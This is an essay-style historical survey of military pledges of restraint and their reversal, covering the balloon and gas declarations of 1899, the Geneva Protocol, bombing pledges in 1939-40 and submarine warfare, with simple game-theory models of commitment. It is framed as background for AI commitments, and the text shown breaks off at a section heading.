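# Pledges of Military Restraint and Their Reversal, and What They Suggest about AI Commitments

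## What counts as a pledge of restraint, and as its reversal

A pledge of restraint is a public promise not to develop, hold, use or export a military capability. Governments have made such promises since at least 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire, then at war, agreed not to use poisoned bullets. In 1868 a conference of European powers renounced small exploding projectiles, and over the next century and a half governments promised limits on gas, aerial bombing, submarines, biological weapons and landmines. Some of these promises have lasted, but others collapsed in the first large war that tested them. Governments that abandoned a promise often justified it by saying that an enemy already had the weapon or was about to use it.

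Governments and AI companies now make similar promises about AI. One way to forecast whether they will keep them is to start from a base rate, the share of comparable past pledges that failed. That share depends heavily on what counts as a pledge and what counts as a failure.

### Forms and objects

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present, counts tacit understandings as arms control along with formal treaties. A pledge of restraint is narrower, because someone has to state it in public. For example, Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers caught with one (CNAS web edition). Germany showed restraint, but if it made no public promise, it had no pledge to reverse.

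Pledges take four main forms. A treaty binds its parties in law and usually has an exit clause that says when and how a party may withdraw. In a joint declaration, several governments announce a common limit, often without legal force. A unilateral policy is one government's statement about its own conduct, which it can replace with another. A company policy works in much the same way. A firm announces what it will not build or sell, or what it will not let customers do with its product. A pledge's title is a poor guide to its form. The Hague "declarations" of 1899 were in effect treaties, with ratification procedures and notice periods.

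Pledges also differ in what they rule out. A government can renounce developing a weapon, possessing it, using it first, using it at all, or exporting it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but left governments free to make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. Many states declared when they ratified the 1925 protocol that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy used gas against them. Their pledge was therefore conditional, meaning that it held only while named others kept to the same limit, and in practice this turned a ban on any use into a ban on first use.

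The object of a pledge also matters because soldiers attacked with a weapon know that the enemy has used it, but a government can develop one in a closed laboratory without anyone outside knowing.

### How a pledge ends

A reversal is an open change of policy that permits what the pledge ruled out. Henry VIII of England's gun ban is a simple example, although the ban was domestic and not a commitment to a rival. In 1523 he forbade anyone earning less than 100 pounds a year to own a gun, but in 1543, while at war with France, he authorised guns for every male aged 16 or older.

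A secret breach differs from an open reversal because the government still wants others to believe the promise. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while building its second-generation biological weapons programme, and continued the programme into the 1990s.

A government reinterprets a pledge when it keeps the words but changes what it takes them to forbid. After German troops released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, Germany answered Allied protests by arguing that the Hague declaration on gas covered only gas delivered by projectile. Scharre and Lamberth accept that this was technically correct, but note that Germany had already fired gas-filled shells twice, with little effect. Armies have also departed from the wording of a pledge while keeping to its purpose. The wording of the 1868 ban covers tracer rounds and small grenade projectiles, but armies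 do not design them to explode inside the body, the injury the delegates wanted to prevent.

A government that uses an exit clause makes a lawful withdrawal. The United States did this in 2002, when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had limited defences against long-range missiles, after giving six months' notice. As after any other reversal, the government is then openly free to do what it had renounced, but it has broken no rule and has warned the other parties. Expiry requires no decision, because the pledge ends on a date the parties fixed when they made it.

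### A pledge that expired: the balloon declaration of 1899

The best-known pledge to expire is the ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, which Russia proposed at the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899. Holls, in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, records that a sub-committee first voted for a perpetual ban. The full committee then unanimously cut the term to five years, on the motion of the American delegate, Captain Crozier. Balloons of the time drifted with the wind, and the delegates thought them too inaccurate to hit a military target without endangering bystanders. The short term preserved what Holls calls "liberty of action" in case inventors produced something better.

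The resulting *Declaration (IV,1)* of 1899 (in the International Committee of the Red Cross's treaty database) also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". It lasted only five years and bound the parties only in wars among themselves. It ceased to bind them once a state outside the agreement joined the war, and any party could leave on a year's notice.

The declaration lapsed on 4 September 1905, and no pledge replaced it for two years. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, steerable airships had arrived and aeroplanes were developing quickly. Belgium proposed renewing the declaration. France and Russia opposed this in committee, and the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1907) reported that Germany would agree only if everyone else did. The delegates adopted a new declaration, to run until the close of a third peace conference, but Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Russia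 never signed it. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists Britain and the United States as the only great powers to ratify the new one.

Those two had little to give up. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the American military lawyer Ted Richard, describes their military air programmes in 1907 as negligible, while France was the leading air power and Germany had a significant fleet of airships.

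During the Italo-Turkish war, a newspaper dispatch reported that an Italian airship had dropped a bomb on the town of Zanzour, near Tripoli, and killed four noncombatants. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, concluded that the declaration bound neither side. Turkey had signed it, but Italy had not, and Italy's absence was enough to release Turkey too.

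The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration never expired. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that it "is not binding and will not be observed". The declaration was not binding in that war under its own terms, because the Axis powers, France and the Soviet Union were not parties. But the United States never gave the formal notice that withdrawal requires, and the treaty list in the Dutch government's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows no renunciation by any party. The declaration's status has some practical importance again, because Ukraine has been sending explosive-carrying balloons into Russia. Neither country is a party, but the United States and China are, and Richard recommends that Washington withdraw formally before the matter arises.

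### Why governments promise restraint

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the motives for arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage. A government may want to reduce the number of weapons in the world, remove a weapon that would make a crisis more dangerous, or secure a limit that constrains its rival more than itself. The paper argues that policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims at once, as the Nixon administration did in negotiating the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Governments may also want to save money, as the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did when they sought to avoid an expensive race in warships.

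A weapon's military value works against these motives. Scharre and Lamberth treat the appeal of a ban as a balance between that value and the weapon's perceived horribleness, and they judge military value to matter more. The votes of 1899 support this view. The delegates accepted a ban on bombing from balloons, which hardly anyone could do effectively. On automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted but which would plainly be useful, nine states voted for a ban, six voted against and six abstained. Russia was the only great power among the nine. A long list of pledges therefore does not by itself show much willingness to give things up, since some pledges required their makers to give up almost nothing at the time.

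### Why the promise is fragile

Holls remarked that a government that accepts a limit on its arms is promising to be "more or less unready" when a national crisis comes. A small model shows the difficulty precisely. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or adopt a new weapon. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

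| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to mutual adoption (1 each). Suppose they meet only once. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from adoption. If B adopts, A gets 0 from restraint, the worst payoff, and 1 from adoption. Adoption is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both adopt and get 1. A prior promise doesn't change this outcome, because it doesn't change either state's incentive to adopt.

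Political scientists say two parties have a commitment problem when they can see a bargain both would prefer, but neither can credibly bind itself to keep it. Fearon set out the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states fight costly wars when a settlement would leave both better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman see the same puzzle in arming, which uses up resources to reach an outcome the two sides could have negotiated.

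Restraint becomes possible when the same two states face the choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to adopt the weapon permanently if the other adopts it. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much a government values the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it yields 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more. A government with *d* at 0.9 compares 30 with 13 and holds back. One with *d* at 0.2, perhaps because it expects the war to be decided this season, compares 3.75 with 4.25 and adopts the weapon.

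The promise is harder to sustain if A can hide its adoption. If A can hide it for *k* rounds, it collects 4 in each of them before B responds, and the condition tightens to *d* raised to the power *k* being at least one third. When *d* is 0.9, the promise holds with a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. If B can never find out, A gains by cheating however much it values the future. Inspection would help, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it is the main obstacle, because it has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state.

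The table is a simplification, and its result depends heavily on the payoff for adopting the weapon against a restrained rival. If the weapon is not very useful, so that this payoff is 2 instead of 4, each state does best by matching the other, and its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With the original numbers and a single round, a government would have adopted the weapon whatever its rival did, so the rival's conduct doesn't explain the decision. With the lower number, or with repeated play, that conduct can be the real cause. Governments in these two situations might well issue the same public statement.

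### Reprisal and the rival-use reason

Scharre and Lamberth write that "the fear of enemy reprisal", not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war. They use "reprisal" for any retaliation, but the law of war defines it more narrowly, as an otherwise unlawful act of war done in answer to an enemy's unlawful act, to make the enemy stop. A government that claims a reprisal is therefore asserting that the enemy committed the act, that the act was unlawful, and that the response is meant to end it. The justification lapses once the enemy stops.

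The rival-use reason, that a rival already uses or will soon use the renounced capability, requires much less. The rival may have broken no rule, like Italy with its airships, and the government need not offer to resume its restraint if the rival changes course. In an anticipatory reversal, a government gives up its pledge before the rival has adopted the capability, because it expects the rival to do so. It may be right to do this, since in the table adopting is better than being the only one to hold back. But two governments that reason this way about each other can both abandon a limit that neither had yet broken, and each one's adoption will then seem to confirm the other's expectation.

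Whether a rival's conduct caused a reversal or merely excused it depends on what the government had promised, what the rival had done, and when the government decided to reverse. The promise is easy to get wrong. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, write that Germany bombed Liège from a zeppelin in August 1914 despite the Hague prohibitions of 1899 and 1907, but the first balloon declaration had expired nine years earlier and Germany had never signed the second. If any Hague rule applied to the raid, it was the separate rule against bombarding undefended towns. The rival's conduct has to be judged by what officials knew or believed when they made the decision, which may differ from both what the rival was doing and what the government later told the public.

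The date of the decision is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because governments choose when to announce a reversal and seldom publish the discussions that came before. Staff plans, training orders and procurement contracts can help. If they show that a government had decided to use the weapon before its rival used it, the rival's use cannot have been the reason, though the government might still have decided because it expected that use.

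## Retaliation in kind: poison gas and the bombing of cities

Germany's preparations help date its decision to launch the first large gas attack of the First World War. By January 1915 the army had completed field trials with chlorine, obtained the equipment and assigned troops for training, according to a history of chemical weapons by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1971). The attack came at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April. Each side later argued that it was no longer bound by the promise made at The Hague in 1899 because the other had used gas first.

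### The gas declaration of 1899

That promise was narrow. In the ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agree to abstain from using "projectiles the sole object of which" is "the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". As worded, this did not cover gas released from a cylinder, or a shell that also scattered shrapnel. The declaration had no expiry date, unlike the balloon declaration from the same conference, but its other terms were the same, including the one that released every party once a state outside the agreement joined the war.

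Britain joined the gas declaration only on 30 August 1907, the date of its accession note in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907). Accounts differ on who else had ratified. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) names the United States and Japan as the only major powers outside the declaration. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988) names Serbia and Turkey as the only belligerents of 1915 that had not ratified the Hague agreements. If Weekly's list holds for the gas declaration, the declaration had ceased to bind anyone before Ypres. A separate Hague rule, adopted in both 1899 and 1907, forbade "poison or poisoned weapons" whatever the means of delivery.

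### Tear gas, then chlorine

Armies used irritants before they used lethal gas. The Paris police had for some years used grenades filled with ethyl bromoacetate, a tear gas, and a conscripted policeman apparently brought some back to the front after leave. SIPRI has little doubt that the French army was using tear-gas grenades and rifle cartridges soon after the war began. Germany fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle on 27 October 1914. The French troops apparently noticed nothing unusual, but a German commentator later called the attack retaliation for the French cartridges. On 31 January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 shells of another irritant at the Russians at Bolimow, where the weather was too cold for it to vaporise properly.

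British officers had also asked about "stink bombs" for clearing dug-outs. Chemists at Imperial College in London offered the army an irritant that the British did not consider poisonous enough to break the Hague rules. The army still rejected it because it feared this would lead the enemy to use one too.

In SIPRI's account, the German Supreme Command came to chlorine after trench warfare had stopped both armies. Germany had almost exhausted its pre-war stock of explosives, and the Allied blockade had cut off the nitrates it needed to make more. Industrial chemists then proposed gas that would injure or kill. Fear that France would be first with something worse plays little part in this account, though German officers had some reason for it. French officers were studying tactics for tear-gas weapons when the war began, and France introduced its own irritant artillery shell in March 1915.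 That shell cannot have been the reason for the German decision, because the German trials were over by January. SIPRI also judges that a command already firing irritants in bulk would probably have turned to lethal chemicals sooner or later.

### Ypres and the Allied reply

Late in the afternoon of 22 April, German troops opened cylinders in their front trenches and let the wind carry the chlorine towards the French lines. Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap four miles wide. The Supreme Command had treated the attack as a trial and refused the local commanders extra reserves, so Germany could not exploit the gap. In all its attacks at Ypres, Germany released 498 tons of chlorine from 20,730 cylinders.

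Estimates of the dead vary widely. Weekly gives 5,000 French dead and 10,000 wounded on the first day, and another 5,000 dead in an attack on Canadian troops 36 hours later. The Canadian figure looks too high, because Colonel Prentiss of the US Chemical Warfare Service put the entire British Empire's gas deaths for the whole war at 8,100. British medical posts recorded more than 7,000 chlorine casualties in April and May 1915, of whom more than 350 died, but these figures probably omit the Canadians and many men who died in the field. General Foulkes, who commanded the British chemical troops, estimated 10,000 casualties and 3,000 deaths.

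Germany argued in its legal defence that a cylinder is not a projectile. Fritz Haber, the chemist in charge of the work, had suggested cylinders because shells were scarce and the Supreme Command doubted that shells could spread gas over a large enough area. The legal argument therefore suited a choice that Germany had already made on other grounds, and it did not address the rule against poison. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, predicted in his diary that the world would "rage about it at first and then imitate us".

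The Allies decided to retaliate in kind at the beginning of May. By June Sir John French, the British commander, was asking for a tenth of his future artillery shells to carry chemicals, though the Ministry of Munitions took nearly two years to supply anything close to that. In September 1915 British troops used chlorine from cylinders at Loos, in northern France. The enemy's use of gas looks like the real cause of Britain's decision, because the army had turned down even an irritant the previous winter and did not consider irritants again until after Ypres.

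Retaliation did not restore the limit. Prentiss estimated how much gas the armies used in battle, in thousands of tons:

| | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.9 | 7.0 | 15 | 28 |
| France | 0.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| British Empire | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| All belligerents | 3.6 | 15 | 35 | 59 |

If the Allies used gas as a reprisal to make Germany stop using it, the reprisal failed. The British Lieutenant General Sir Charles Ferguson justified using gas differently. He called it cowardly, but argued that Britain had to kill or disable more men than the enemy did, even if this meant "copying the enemy in his choice of weapons". A German offer to give up gas would not have achieved his aim, which was to win.

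Germany introduced phosgene in December 1915 and mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs, in July 1917. By July 1918 gas shells made up half of a typical German divisional ammunition dump. Prentiss put total gas casualties at about 1.3 million, including at least 91,000 deaths. SIPRI treats these totals as very rough, because only Britain and the United States kept reasonably adequate casualty records. Prentiss's estimate for Russia, 475,000 casualties and 56,000 deaths, accounts for more than half of the deaths in his total.

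### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

At Versailles the victors forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. In 1922 five powers drafted a wider prohibition at Washington, but it never took effect because France objected to an article on submarines and refused to sign. By then Britain and France were pointing out that states had broken the earlier treaties without penalty, and that only a country's own readiness could secure compliance.

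The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned gas however an army delivered it, which closed the loophole Germany had used at Ypres. It provided for no inspection and no penalties. France was the first country to ratify it, in 1926, and reserved the right to retaliate in kind against an enemy that infringed it. Weekly counts some 30 states that entered reservations of this kind. The reservations reduced the ban to one on first use and gave governments a respectable reason to keep making gas, since a threat to retaliate requires a stock of it. SIPRI describes such a stock as both a sanction for the treaty and a form of insurance.

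Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928 without any reservation, so its promise was stronger than that of countries that attached reservations. In 1935 and 1936 it used mustard gas in Ethiopia, first in bombs and then sprayed from groups of aircraft. Ethiopia had ratified the protocol a month before the first reports of attacks. Mustard gas was especially effective against Ethiopian soldiers because most were barefoot and they had no protective clothing, and Italy had little reason to fear retaliation.

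Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it. From 1937 it used gas against China, and the decision did not need high-level approval. By 1939 China had alleged 886 instances, and its protests to the League of Nations brought no help.

### Gas held back, 1939 to 1945

When war began in Europe, Britain asked Germany whether it would observe the protocol. Germany replied through the Swiss minister in London that it would observe the prohibitions for the duration of the war, but would keep "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed them. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, read the reply to the House of Lords (Hansard, *War and Civilians*, 1939). Germany's condition went further than a right of reprisal, because Germany did not promise to resume observing the prohibitions if the enemy did.

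Neither side used gas on the battlefield in Europe, although Germany murdered prisoners with poison gas in its concentration camps. SIPRI concludes that at the end of 1939 no major belligerent was ready to start gas warfare, but each suspected that its enemies were. These suspicions contributed to the build-up of stocks. SIPRI estimates that the United States held 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, Germany 70,000, Britain 35,000 and Japan 7,500. Other estimates for Germany range from 62,000 to 250,000 tons. Only Germany had nerve gases, which were far more toxic than anything from the previous war, but it believed that the Allies had them too.

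Britain came close to planning its own first use of gas. On the evidence SIPRI cites, British leaders would probably have used gas if German troops had gained a foothold on English beaches in 1940, because they thought it so important to dislodge them. German planners expected this. Britain never had to make the decision, but a gas attack would have broken its promise, and it could not have justified the attack as a response to German gas use, because Germany had not used gas in the war.

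Threats became more explicit as the stocks grew. In May 1942 Churchill declared that Britain would treat a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself, and would respond by dropping gas on military objectives across Germany. The United States had not ratified the protocol, so its pledge rested on Roosevelt's word. In June 1943 he promised that it would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and that any Axis gas attack would bring retaliation against munitions centres, ports and other military objectives throughout the attacker's territory.

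Governments tried to avoid giving each other a pretext for using gas. Early in the German invasion, the Soviet command reportedly denied its chemical units even smoke-screening materials. Germany kept its gas inside its own borders so that no desperate field commander could use it without permission. Japan had used gas in its war with China, which could not retaliate in kind. Although that war continued, Japan withdrew its forward stocks in the summer of 1944 for fear of American retaliation. Its prime minister, General Tojo, refused an army request to use gas in the Marianas that year. In February 1944 Japan had denied any use of gas and promised not to use it in future, assuming Allied troops also refrained.

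### Roosevelt's appeal and the replies

Governments had no comparable treaty on bombing. The Hague conventions prohibited the bombardment of undefended places but did not protect non-combatants in defended ones from indiscriminate attack, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but the major powers criticised them as unrealistic and never adopted them.

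On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked every government to affirm publicly that it would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, 1939). The next clause made the promise conditional, "upon the understanding" that all of a government's opponents scrupulously observed the same rules, but Roosevelt did not say who would judge whether they had.

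Britain accepted the same day. The British Embassy (1939) replied that Britain's settled policy was already to confine bombing to "strictly military objectives", on the understanding that its opponents would do the same. The French reply, forwarded in Bullitt's *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (1939), limited bombing to military objectives and reserved the right to any appropriate action if the adversary did not comply. On 3 September the British Government (1939) and France repeated the pledge in a joint declaration. Hitler wrote that he "unconditionally" endorsed the request, but added that his orders of course depended on opposing air forces keeping to the same rule. In his Reichstag speech on 1 September, quoted in The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939), he had threatened an enemy who fought by other methods with an answer that would "deprive him of hearing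 and sight".

Roosevelt's formula named civilian populations and unfortified cities, but the replies instead named military objectives, which can lie inside cities. Under British instructions to commanders, which the British Embassy gave the Americans on 12 September, troops in billets, a transport convoy passing through a town, and a troopship at a commercial wharf were "unquestionably military objectives". Bombing them might still be unjustified if the risk to civilians was out of proportion to the target's importance, and the commander had to decide in each case.

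### From Warsaw to the Ruhr

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September, a British minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1943). Two weeks later Germany openly dropped its restraint. Kirk (1939), in *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a communiqué from Hitler's headquarters that blamed the Poles for calling on townspeople to resist. It said German forces would now break resistance in such places "with all the means at its disposal", and that the Polish government was entirely responsible for what happened to the inhabitants. Hitler had originally made his promise depend on what opposing air forces did, but the communiqué did not accuse Polish aircraft of anything. It replaced that condition with a requirement that the enemy not defend its own towns, which hardly any country under invasion could meet. On 18 September Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to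 the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, wrote that he was "deeply shocked".

Britain could now have claimed release from its own pledge. When a peer asked Halifax whether Hitler's declaration covered all fronts or only a war between Germany and Britain, Halifax saw no such limit in its wording. Yet the War Cabinet confined British bombers to purely military targets and waited to see what Germany did in the west. *Collapse in the West*, a chapter of the Royal Air Force's official history, attributes part of this caution to the French, who had weak air defences and feared for their cities. For eight months Britain did not retaliate for the breach in Poland, which suggests that the condition in its pledge mattered less than what British and French leaders expected to gain or lose.

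Meanwhile the British Air Staff wanted to attack the Ruhr, which held about 60 per cent of Germany's vital war industry. Throughout the winter it argued that a German invasion of the Low Countries should trigger the attack. The Allied Supreme War Council agreed on 22 and 23 April 1940, but the War Cabinet kept the final decision and meant to consider, among other things, how many Allied civilians German bombs were killing.

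The invasion began on 10 May. The Press Association's *German Bombings* reported that the Allies that day reserved the right to take "appropriate action" if Germany bombed civilians. That night nine British bombers attacked roads, railways and bridges in and around four German towns west of the Rhine, and the next night 36 attacked the roads out of München-Gladbach. The cabinet regarded these as attacks on an army's supply routes. On 14 May German aircraft bombed Rotterdam while the city was negotiating its surrender, killing nearly 1,000 people and leaving 78,000 homeless. On 15 May the cabinet approved attacks on the Ruhr.

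*Collapse in the West* says Rotterdam removed the cabinet's remaining doubts. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume on war and civilians, disagrees, quoting the view that the decision to bomb Germany was "the realisation of a concept long-since formulated". The dates support part of each account. The Air Staff's plan was months older than Rotterdam, and the Allies had approved it in principle three weeks earlier. But the cabinet had refused permission on 10 and 11 May and gave it the day after the raid. The cabinet also had a motive unrelated to any German breach. The French front was collapsing, and the Air Staff hoped that raids on Germany would provoke the Luftwaffe into bombing Britain instead of the French army. The official history calls the Ruhr attack "an informal invitation to the Luftwaffe to bomb London".

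The invitation had no immediate effect. Of the 78 crews sent against oil plants on the first night, only 24 claimed to have found them. In the following days Germany diverted no bombers from France to reply. But according to the same Italian-published volume, the raid was all Hitler needed to order an air war against England, which was to open with a "retaliatory act of annihilation".

### London, Berlin and the Blitz

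In August 1940 the German air force was attacking military targets and the arms industry in Britain, and Hitler had forbidden raids on London without his personal permission. On the night of 24 August, crews looking for Rochester and Thameshaven bombed central London by mistake, according to Sarkar's *Saturday, 7 September 1940*. The Past's *The Battle of Britain* recounts that Churchill took this as a deliberate attack on civilians and ordered raids on Berlin. Hitler then allowed attacks on London. At first the priority was still targets essential to the war, not the population, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. The heavy raids began on 7 September. By May 1941 the Luftwaffe had attacked London more than 70 times, killing over 20,000 civilians and destroying around a million homes, according to The National Archives' *Beginning of the London Blitz* (2015).

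Each side could claim to be the one retaliating, mainly by choosing where to begin the story and which raids to leave out. A British minister could start with Warsaw and Rotterdam, and describe the Ruhr raid as a response to them and the bombing of Berlin as a response to the bombing of London. A German official could start with the British bombing of German towns in May, dismiss the stray bombs of 24 August as an accident contrary to Hitler's orders, and describe the Blitz as a response to the bombing of Berlin.

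A government at war judges its own raids by the orders it gave its crews, but it judges the enemy's by the damage, which is all it sees. Night bombing widened the gap between orders and damage. The RAF had moved to night raids after heavy losses in daylight in September 1939, and crews who missed the Ruhr oil plants were still dropping bombs on Germany. From the ground, a force that aimed at factories and missed could look much like one that aimed at houses.

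When two states have each promised to hold back only as long as the other does, such errors can end the limit without either government setting out to break it. Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a probability *p* that one side mistakes a stray raid for a deliberate one and abandons the limit. The limit then survives *n* weeks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, it has about a 26 per cent chance of lasting half a year. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 88 per cent.

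### A clear line or a weak weapon

The American strategist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation for why the two sides in the European war attacked each other's cities but did not use gas against each other. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that enemies who cannot negotiate need a limit that both can recognize without discussion. "No gas" is such a limit, but if some gas were allowed, the two sides would probably disagree about how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, "only military targets" is a poor limit, because every raid near a town raises again the question of what counts as a military target.

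The Hague declaration had not drawn the line at "no gas", and in 1914 and 1915 armies moved in small steps from police grenades to irritant shells to chlorine, with each side able to say that the other had taken the first step. Two incidents from the Second World War show how a clear line made mistakes easier to correct. In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most of whom died of carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen. The bodies turned such bright colours that German officials suspected gas and began to prepare retaliation, until post-mortems ruled it out. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an American gas dump and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The American commander contacted his German counterpart and persuaded him that it was an accident. Mistakes about the bombing of cities were harder to correct, because nobody could tell from a ruined street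 what the crew had been aiming at.

Clarity did not protect everyone, however. The use of chlorine at Ypres and mustard gas in Ethiopia was unmistakable. A clear line makes a breach easy to recognise, but this deters a government only if the victim or its allies can punish it. A breach also did not have to set off a general gas war. SIPRI reports that Japan was prepared to overlook small-scale use of gas by the Allies to avoid one.

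The rival explanation is that armies gave up little by not using gas. Gas depended on the weather, slowed an advance, and took up scarce transport with masks, protective clothing and decontaminants. German officers saw no place for it in the fast campaigns of 1939 to 1942. General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote that it would have strained supply "to the breaking point". F. J. Brown, who studied American gas policy, concluded that armies held back more because they had never accepted gas as an ordinary weapon than because they feared retaliation. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro later compared gas, bombing and submarines to study similar questions.

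Gas could be an effective weapon, though. By Prentiss's figures, it caused about 11 casualties per ton in the First World War, compared with about 5 for high explosive, and mustard gas caused 36. Its value depended on how well masks protected the enemy and whether the enemy was moving. Ethiopia and China are therefore poor tests. Troops there were easy targets because they lacked protection, and they could not retaliate with gas, so either explanation predicts that Italy and Japan would use it.

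Normandy is a better test of whether fear of retaliation or low military value explains German restraint. The American general Omar Bradley believed that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have made the Allies lose their foothold. British planners who considered starting gas warfare in 1943 expected gas to add nothing decisive to the bombing of Germany, but thought German gas on the Normandy beaches would be decisive. Germany had the stocks and did not use them. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, testified that sensible army officers thought gas "utterly insane", because the Allies controlled the air and German cities were unprepared. Fear of retaliation explains German restraint at Normandy much better than low military value does. Low value may be enough to explain restraint in the campaigns of 1939 to 1941, when stocks were small and speed mattered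 most.

Bombing does less to distinguish the explanations. Air forces thought it very useful, so a theory based on military value also predicts that the limit would fail. That theory explains the timing better than Schelling's argument does, because "only military targets" was as vague in October 1939 as in May 1940, and Britain kept to that limit until it badly wanted to hit the Ruhr. The vagueness helps to explain why neither government could then find a point at which both would agree to stop.

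The Pacific war in 1945 fits neither explanation well. After heavy American losses at Iwo Jima, General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, favoured considering gas against Japanese caves and tunnels. Germany's surrender removed the British objection that using gas in Asia would provoke German gas attacks on England. American planners still overestimated Japan's ability to retaliate, and supply was difficult. But SIPRI also cites evidence that planners took Roosevelt's refusal for granted until he died in April, and that officials in Washington seriously considered gas only after that. The United States was still preparing for the possible use of gas in the invasion of Japan when the atomic bomb became available.

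## A decision older than its stated reason: submarine warfare

Armies could usually fight without gas, but a submarine was of little use against trade if it had to warn merchant ships before attacking them. Governments still promised several times between 1915 and 1936 to give that warning. Germany abandoned the promise in both world wars and blamed British conduct. The United States abandoned it on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Naval papers show that planning for the German decision of 1917 and the American one of 1941 began before the events that officials later gave as the reason.

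### Warning, search and the safety of the crew

Before submarines, a warship could stop a merchant ship, search it for goods useful to the enemy's war effort, and seize or sometimes sink it. The warship had to give warning first, and could sink the ship only after making sure the people on board were safe. Lawyers call these the cruiser rules. A crew that refused to stop or resisted the search lost this protection.

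A cruiser's guns and armour let it do all this at little risk. A submarine depends on stealth and exposes itself when it surfaces to hail a ship, as the John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader 2026* (2026) explains. It has too few men to put a boarding party on a captured vessel and no room for prisoners. A single gun on a merchant ship is a much greater threat to a submarine than to a cruiser, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book on the American decision of 1941.

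As early as May 1915, in a note reproduced in the document collection *The sinking of the Lusitania*, the US government objected to the "practical impossibility" of using submarines against trade without breaking the rules. An American demand that Germany obey the cruiser rules therefore came close to a demand that it stop using submarines against trade.

### The war zone of 1915

On 4 February 1915 the German Admiralty declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February its submarines would destroy every enemy merchant ship they found there, even when they could not save the crew and passengers. The Admiralty warned that neutral ships would also be in danger, because on 31 January Britain had ordered the misuse of neutral flags.

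Germany's larger complaint was the British blockade. It believed that Britain's restrictions on neutral trade with Germany already broke international law, and that Germany should not be the only one to obey it. Germany was justifying its submarine attacks as a reprisal for a different kind of alleged breach, since Britain was not torpedoing merchant ships.

The dates suggest that the campaign did not originate with the flag order. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, an article on the U-boat campaign, traces the public debate to 22 December 1914, almost six weeks before the order, when Admiral Tirpitz threatened submarine war on the Allies in an interview with an American news agency. The blockade could still have been the origin, since it was already a real grievance. The United States itself sent Britain a protest about neutral rights on 28 December.

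The United States answered the declaration on 10 February. It argued that, without an effective blockade, a navy's only right over neutral ships was to stop and search them, and that suspicion that some ships flew false flags could not justify attacks on every ship in an area. It said it would hold Germany to "a strict accountability" for American ships and lives. On 7 May a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 128 Americans. Another sank the liner *Arabic* three months later, and on 18 September Germany promised to stop sinking passenger ships without warning and to give civilians 30 minutes to leave, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Germany wanted to avoid a break with the United States and hoped the world would then see Britain as the only violator of neutral rights.

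### The Sussex pledge and its condition

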